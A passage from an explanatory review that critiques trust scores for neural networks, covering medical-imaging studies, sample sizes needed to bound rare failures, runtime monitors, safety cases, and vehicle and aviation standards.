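Scoring confidence by its absolute gap from the target does less harm if the target is a success rate rather than the result of a single answer. *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) samples a group of answers to each question and compares the stated confidence with the share that are right. If each answer has a 0.7 chance of being right and groups contain four answers, stating a confidence of 0.75 minimizes the expected gap. If the target were the result of a single answer, stating 1 would minimize it.

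### Composite trust scores and their weights

Some researchers combine several signals. Yu, Niu and He (2026), in *Answer-Level Trust Selection for Physical Vision-Language Reasoning*, score the answers of models that watch a video and estimate a quantity such as an object's speed. The question includes a number as context. Their method, ATS, asks the model again without the video, with a different number in the text, with a request for step-by-step reasoning, and several times with nothing changed. It turns the replies into eight scores between 0 and 1 and adds them up using hand-chosen weights.

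They compared these weights with equal weights, weights learned from data, and a method that uses only agreement among repeated answers. In the table, accuracy gives partial credit for close estimates, so an estimate that is 25% off scores 0.7. The first two columns of results are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the last two are averages over 20 models when each method accepts half of the answers.

| Method | Accuracy of accepted half | AURC (lower is better) | Consistent wrong answers rejected | Comparable right answers kept |
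| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement only | 0.499 | 0.534 | 1.3% | 98.6% |
| ATS, hand-set weights | 0.489 | 0.530 | 40.9% | 72.7% |
| ATS, equal weights | 0.444 | 0.566 | 42.4% | 72.3% |
| ATS, learned weights | 0.412 | 0.598 | 37.9% | 77.7% |

Agreement almost never catches an error that the model repeats. ATS catches many more, but still fewer than the 50% that would be rejected by accepting half of the answers at random, so it gives these errors higher trust scores than the average answer. The hand-set weights rank answers overall about as well as agreement alone.

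The weights are guesses about which signals predict a good answer. The weighted sum isn't a probability, so a total of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of being right. Small random changes to the weights hardly affect the results, but equal weights do clearly worse. The learned weights do worse still, which suggests that the validation data were a poor guide to the right combination.

Some of the eight scores also measure something other than correctness. One, meant to flag implausible sizes, is exp(−|ln y| / 5), where y is the estimate. It gives 1 to an answer of 1 kilometre but 0.25 to the same distance written as 1,000 metres. Another falls if the estimate changes in proportion to the number in the text. Such a change suggests an error if the number is irrelevant, but a model that judges speed from the stated length of a car should double its estimate when the stated length doubles. ATS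 with hand-set weights rejected 95.8% of the wrong answers that followed the number, but kept only 11.1% of the right answers in the comparison group.

Weights have a clearer meaning when they express what a user values. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) combines ratings of whole models for qualities such as fairness, privacy and robustness. In one comparison, GPT-4 came first when robustness had the most weight, and Llama-2 came first when avoiding toxic language had the most weight or when all weights were equal. Steinle therefore draws many sets of weights at random, centred on the user's priorities, and counts how often each model comes first. No experiment can show that a user is wrong to value privacy over robustness, but a tester can check the weights in ATS against labelled examples because they are claims about which signals predict correct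 answers.

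## What these scores can and cannot show for safety-critical use

Hryniowski and colleagues hope that the trust matrix will help regulators certify neural networks for uses such as healthcare, finance and security. Good scores on a test set would support certification only if all of the following were true:

- The test questions resemble the ones the network will meet in use.
- A higher score means less of the harm that matters.
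- There are enough tests to limit how often rare failures can happen.
- The network and its surroundings stay the same after the test.

Medical researchers already report these scores as evidence that a network can be trusted, so their studies are a good place to check whether the conditions hold.

### Trust scores in medicine

In *Towards Trustworthy Healthcare AI*, Ma, Xi and colleagues (2022) trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and tested them on 400 images, 200 of them positive. They compared two established designs, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, with Swin-B, a newer design that relates distant parts of an image to each other. Their trust score is the average question-answer trust over the positive images.

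| Network | Infections missed (of 200) | False alarms (of 200) | Trust score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, 200 epochs | 10 | 0 | 0.923 |
| DenseNet-121, 200 epochs | 11 | 1 | 0.922 |
| Swin-B, 30 epochs | 16 | 0 | 0.943 |
| Swin-B, 50 epochs | 14 | 0 | 0.959 |
| Swin-B, 200 epochs | 10 | 0 | 0.963 |

After 200 epochs, Swin-B made as many errors as ResNet-50, but Ma and colleagues conclude from its trust score that it is significantly more trustworthy. At least part of the 0.040 gap between their scores comes from Swin-B's higher confidence in right answers. Ma and colleagues rescaled the outputs so that confidence is never below 0.5, so a missed infection scores at most 0.5. Ten missed infections can therefore add at most 10 × 0.5 / 200 = 0.025 to the average. A doctor who acts on every answer would miss the same number of infections with either network.

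Swin-B trained for 30 epochs missed six more infections than ResNet-50 but had a higher trust score. The six extra misses could be due to chance, but a regulator who chose by trust score would pick the network that missed more infections in the test.

Ma and colleagues argue that the score is valid because other researchers have adopted it for medical applications, but adoption doesn't show that it predicts anything about patients. Their heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the answer, show that ResNet-50 sometimes relied on shoulders and arms and ignored the lungs, a problem the score can't detect. *A Trust-Based Methodology to Evaluate Deep Learning Models for Automatic Diagnosis* builds a different trust score from this kind of evidence, measuring how closely the influential pixels cluster around the damaged part of an eye. The models with higher accuracy scored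 lower on this measure.

Ma, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Building a Trustworthy Deep Learning Framework for Medical Image Analysis*, report trust scores for networks that detect pneumonia. Their simplest network found only 41.3% of the pneumonia cases but had a trust score of 0.897. This is impossible under the published definition, because the network missed 58.7% of positive cases and each miss scores at most 0.5, so the average can't exceed 0.413 + 0.587 × 0.5 = 0.71. The scores of the two improved networks are also higher than the definition allows, so the calculation must have differed from the description. A reader who saw only the 0.897 could not tell that the network missed most of the cases.

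### What a score above 0.8 means

Intubation is the insertion of a breathing tube into a patient's windpipe. In *Airway Skill Assessment with Spatiotemporal Attention Mechanisms Using Human Gaze* (2025), Ainam, Rahul and colleagues trained a network to judge from video whether an intubation attempt succeeded. They write that clinicians will accept such a model only if it is trustworthy, and that its trustworthiness must be reflected in NetTrustScores above 0.8. They give no reason for choosing 0.8.

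| | Without gaze data | With gaze data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 89.8% | 93.2% |
| Trust, successful attempts | 0.741 | 0.906 |
| Trust, unsuccessful attempts | 0.943 | 0.935 |

The network that also used data on where the person was looking passed the threshold for both classes, while the baseline passed it for only one. But networks of very different quality can pass the same threshold. The table below shows three invented two-class networks, with both exponents set to 1.

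| Network | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | NetTrustScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibrated | 85% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.745 |
| Same answers, full confidence | 85% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Less accurate, hesitant when wrong | 62% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

The calibrated network falls below the 0.8 threshold, but inflating its confidence makes it pass because the score is improper. The last network also passes, although 38% of its answers are wrong. It would be safe if a person reviewed every low-confidence answer, but dangerous without any review. In a two-class task, a score above 0.8 guarantees only that more than 60% of the answers are right.

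The class trust scores in the intubation study also conflict with its other results. The published accuracy, sensitivity and specificity are consistent only if the "positive" class is failed attempts, the rarer class. The baseline recognised 73.7% of the positive class, so its trust score for failed attempts shouldn't exceed 0.87, but the published value is 0.943. Swapping the two labels would remove the conflict. The improvement from 0.741 to 0.906 would then be for failed intubations, which matter more for safety.

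An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Deep Learning for Video-Based Assessment of Endotracheal Intubation Skills*, reports trust scores above 0.8 for right answers about whether an attempt succeeded, and below 0.2 for wrong ones. The network's mean confidence was thus above 0.8 even when it was wrong, so its confidence gives users little warning of an error. The researchers take this high confidence in wrong answers as a sign that the network needs more training data.

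None of these four studies compares trust scores with patient outcomes. Both intubation studies used a manikin. To link the scores to outcomes, researchers would need to follow real cases in which clinicians used networks with different scores, and count the missed diagnoses or failed intubations. Without such evidence, nobody can say whether a network with a score of 0.9 is safer than one with 0.8, or by how much.

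### Test questions and real questions

Ainam and colleagues hope that their network will help train combat medics. Their 454 recordings come from 18 students in health-related subjects practising in a controlled setting, and they acknowledge that they still need data from high-stress situations. According to the earlier study, its manikin also lacked realism and had a standard size, unlike real patients.

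Even when the test images are realistic, the proportion of positive cases can differ from that in actual use. Half of the X-rays in the COVID-19 test were positive, and DenseNet-121 flagged 190 X-rays, 189 of them correctly. Among 10,000 people of whom 1% are infected, the same error rates would produce about 94 true positives and 50 false positives, so the share of flags that are correct would fall from 99% to about 66%.

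Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in. The reliability of the same operating system, for example, varies greatly from site to site. They saw no way to use results from one environment to predict reliability in another.

Engineers can partly solve this by weighting the test results. An operational profile lists the kinds of input a system will meet and the probability of each. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, divide the input space into small cells, estimate how often the network is wrong in each cell, and weight the cells by the profile:

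probability of misclassification per input = Σ P(cell i) × error rate in cell i.

With two cells, day and night, a network might be wrong on 1% of daytime photographs and 20% of night-time ones. If a tenth of the test photographs were taken at night, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 2.9%. For a security camera that operates in darkness half the time, it is 10.5%. Question-answer trust could be weighted the same way, but the result would still be an average of confidence and correctness, whereas an error rate has a direct meaning for the people affected.

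The error rate within a cell includes errors on slightly altered versions of the test images. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue that measuring the proportion of small changes that fool the network is more useful than asking, as many researchers do, whether any such change can fool it. Their reasons are that hardly any network is perfectly robust and that every application tolerates some risk.

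Both parts of the calculation are hard for photographs. For a photograph with 150,528 pixel values, splitting each value's range in half would give 2 to the power 150,528 cells. A developer therefore has to work with a few features or broad categories, which can hide groups of inputs on which the network performs poorly.

The profile itself is also uncertain before anyone has used the system. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which applies the method to teams of language models, uses a range of profiles instead of a single estimate. In the standard form of this approach, if m of M logged uses belong to a category, the probability of that category lies between

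m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s),

where s sets how cautious the estimate is. With s = 2 and a log of 20 uses, two of them at night, the share of night use is between 9% and 18%. The error rate of the day-and-night network is then between 2.7% and 4.5%. A log of 2,000 uses with the same proportions narrows the share to almost exactly 10%.

### A higher average with more severe errors

An average score can rise while the most dangerous errors become more common. The invented example below compares two versions of a network for a self-driving car, each tested on 10,000 images. In a severe error, the network fails to recognise a pedestrian and has confidence 0.99 in its wrong answer. For other errors, such as mistaking one kind of tree for another, its confidence is 0.60.

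| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers | 9,000 at 0.85 | 9,000 at 0.90 |
| Harmless errors | 999 | 980 |
| Severe errors | 1 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| NetTrustScore | 0.805 | 0.849 |

The 19 extra severe errors lower the score by only 0.0007. Raising the confidence of every right answer by a tenth of a percentage point is enough to offset that drop. The severe errors have their own cell in the trust matrix, but that cell would be equally dark in both versions.

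A safety test therefore has to define the severe failures first and count them separately. The tester could then weight the average by harm, but the weights for severe failures would have to be very large. If missing a pedestrian is a million times worse than confusing two trees, the weighted average depends almost entirely on the missed pedestrians, and the tester could just report how many there were.

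### How many tests a rare failure needs

Suppose a network fails with probability p on each test and the tests are independent. The chance that n tests show no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that such a result leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n.

| Tests, all without failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 200 | 1.5% |
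| 2,500 | 0.12% |
| 50,000 | 0.006% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) |

The 2,500 ImageNet photographs used for the first trust matrices therefore cannot show that a failure happens less than about once in 800 images. ResNet-50 made about 610 errors on them, so even this limit could apply only to a specific failure that never occurred. The test images must also be ones in which that failure could occur. To show that a network misidentifies fewer than one stop sign in a million, a tester needs three million images of stop signs.

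If one test fails, the number of tests required rises from 3 million to about 4.7 million. Labelling is another obstacle, because checking 3 million answers at ten seconds per image would take one person more than four working years. Even if just 0.1% of the labels are wrong, there will be thousands of apparent failures to investigate.

Tests that resemble each other provide less evidence than independent ones. The 454 intubation videos come from only 18 people, and a network that misjudges one person's technique will probably do so on every attempt by that person. For a claim about new people, the effective sample size is therefore closer to 18 than to 454.

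How rare failures must be depends on how often the network answers. A car that classifies ten images a second and fails independently on one in a million will fail about once every 28 hours. Some medical networks can be useful with a higher failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately reliable robot could reduce the risk. If doctors miss 10% of infections, the test of 200 positive X-rays is just large enough to be useful. Swin-B missed ten after 200 epochs of training, so its true miss rate could be as high as about 8%, still below the doctors' rate, provided that the X-rays resemble those in the hospital.

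### Lessons from ultra-reliable software

Engineers faced this problem with ordinary software long before neural networks became common. Airliner safety rules require some equipment to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini show that this requirement isn't absurdly strict, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

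They then ask what a period of perfect operation proves. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failure, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 failure-free hours and only a 9% chance of running another 10,000. To have a 50% chance of running another billion, it would first have to run for a billion hours, about 114,000 years, without failure.

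Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach the same conclusion by calculating test times. For a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, the expected time until the first failure is 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once reduces this to 114 years. Fast tests help when the system is used rarely: if it handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time for one copy is 1.3 years. But a flight controller handles at least ten inputs a second, so tests at that speed would save no time.

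When faults are found and fixed through testing, the frequent ones appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

Experience with a development method also gives only limited support. If all n previous projects succeeded and nothing else is known, the expected probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1) / (n + 2). For ten successes this is 11/12, so a developer who has safely deployed ten networks trained in the same way still faces a one in twelve chance that the next one falls short, provided the networks are similar enough to compare.

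In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write that their earlier message still holds but that the limits have moved. Faster computers can run enormous simulated tests, so doubts shift to whether the simulation and the oracle are correct. Littlewood and Strigini also reject a single fixed limit for all systems. A tester can establish a claim with a certain level of confidence, and both the claim and the confidence depend on the system and the evidence.

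Strong prior evidence can reduce the testing needed, but choosing one exact prior probability is hard to justify. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, therefore consider a collection of priors and report the worst prediction any of them gives.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so even a single prompt can have a failure rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) treats each run as an independent trial and estimates how many failures sustained use would bring. At a rate of one harmful answer per 1,000 runs, a service that handles a million such requests a day would produce about 1,000 harmful answers a day. Running one prompt many times doesn't show how the model handles untested prompts.

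### Monitors that run alongside the network

A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks the network's output during use and can overrule it. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a common arrangement for self-driving cars. The main network proposes a manoeuvre, the monitor allows it or intervenes, and a simpler fallback system takes over if necessary, for example to stop the car safely.

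Hryniowski and colleagues suggest using a second classifier to resolve errors that a network makes with low confidence. A monitor needs other evidence, such as data from a different sensor, to catch high-confidence errors as well.

The failure rates of a network and its monitor can be multiplied only if their failures are independent. If each fails once in 1,000 cases, both would then fail together once in a million. But suppose that 1% of journeys are in fog, and that each fails on 10% of those, independently of the other, and never otherwise. Each still fails once in 1,000 journeys overall, but they fail together once in 10,000, a hundred times as often as multiplying the overall rates would suggest. Littlewood and Strigini report that independently written programs showed this kind of dependence in experiments, partly because the same inputs were hard for every program.

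The monitor also needs testing, and its errors can be hard to identify. If it brakes and no accident follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually in a simulation, and the result depends on the simulation's assumptions.

The two kinds of error also have different consequences, since a false positive is an unnecessary intervention and a false negative is a missed danger. Salako and Muhammad give an example with 50,000 decisions, two false positives and two false negatives. If a log recorded only "four failures", the monitor could have missed anywhere from zero to four dangers. They prove bounds for both situations and find that even deliberately cautious use of such incomplete data can produce dangerously optimistic claims. NetTrustScore also loses this distinction because it combines all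 errors into one average.

### Safety arguments

A safety case, or assurance case, is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Each claim rests on narrower claims and finally on evidence. Dong and colleagues propose such a structure for systems that contain neural networks:

1. Engineers search systematically for hazards, such as an underwater robot hitting a pipeline.
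2. They decide how much risk is acceptable, for example no more than with a human operator or an existing system.
3. They trace which combinations of component failures would cause each hazard, and calculate how reliable each component must be.
4. They test whether the network meets its share of the requirement, under the expected conditions of use.

Suppose a collision requires both a missed obstacle and a failed emergency stop. If the target is at most one collision in a million missions and the stop fails one time in 1,000, the network can miss an obstacle on at most one mission in 1,000. This again assumes that the two failures are independent. A tester can check that rate with a few thousand simulated missions, if the simulation is realistic.

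A trust matrix could help with the first step by showing unexpected cases where the network confidently mistakes one class for another, but it can't provide the failure rate that the last step requires.

The argument also has to cover what happens after approval. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the damage has no upper limit. Retraining a network can change its answers to any input, including those it used to get right, so old test results don't automatically apply to the new version. The surroundings can also change, through distribution shift. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend that engineers keep estimating the key quantities while the system is in use.

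Staged deployment makes safety claims much easier to justify, because each stage supports a claim about a short period ahead rather than a fleet's whole lifetime. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal for self-driving cars in which a small early fleet limits the harm while evidence accumulates. By the formula above, 1,000 hours without a failure give a 91% chance of another 100 without one, and 10,000 hours raise this to 99%.

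### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

Standards for road vehicles ask for this kind of argument. Salako and Muhammad summarise the main ones:

| Standard | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| ISO 26262 | Hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems, including software |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise without a fault, because sensors or algorithms aren't good enough for the situation |
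| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety claims for AI in vehicles, extending the two standards above |
| ANSI/UL 4600 | How to examine the evidence for the safety of autonomous systems |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it, and whether a driver could control it. The rating determines how rigorous the development and testing must be. A trust score includes none of these three factors. ISO/PAS 8800 gives guidance on building a convincing argument about an AI component, and a single score would be at most one piece of evidence in that argument.

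IEC 61508 is a general standard for safety-related electronics and software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it recommends statistical testing, most strongly for the highest safety level, but with the caveat that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Engineers disagree about what should follow from this. Some would stop using probabilities for design faults and rely on better development practices. Others defend aviation's practice of certifying software by how it was developed, on the grounds that testing for one failure in a billion hours is impossible. Littlewood and Strigini reply that good practice doesn't guarantee a reliable result, and that there is little hard evidence of how much each practice helps. In their view, if the evidence can't support the required reliability, regulators should refuse the system or openly accept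 a higher risk.

In the 2024 version of its guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to define the conditions in which a network will operate and to show that its data represent them. These demands correspond to the first condition for certification, which a trust score assumes is met.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Providers must include accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them in the instructions for use. The article sets no numerical threshold and prescribes no particular metric. A provider could publish a NetTrustScore alongside the accuracy, but the score doesn't measure robustness or security, so the provider would still have to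 demonstrate both.
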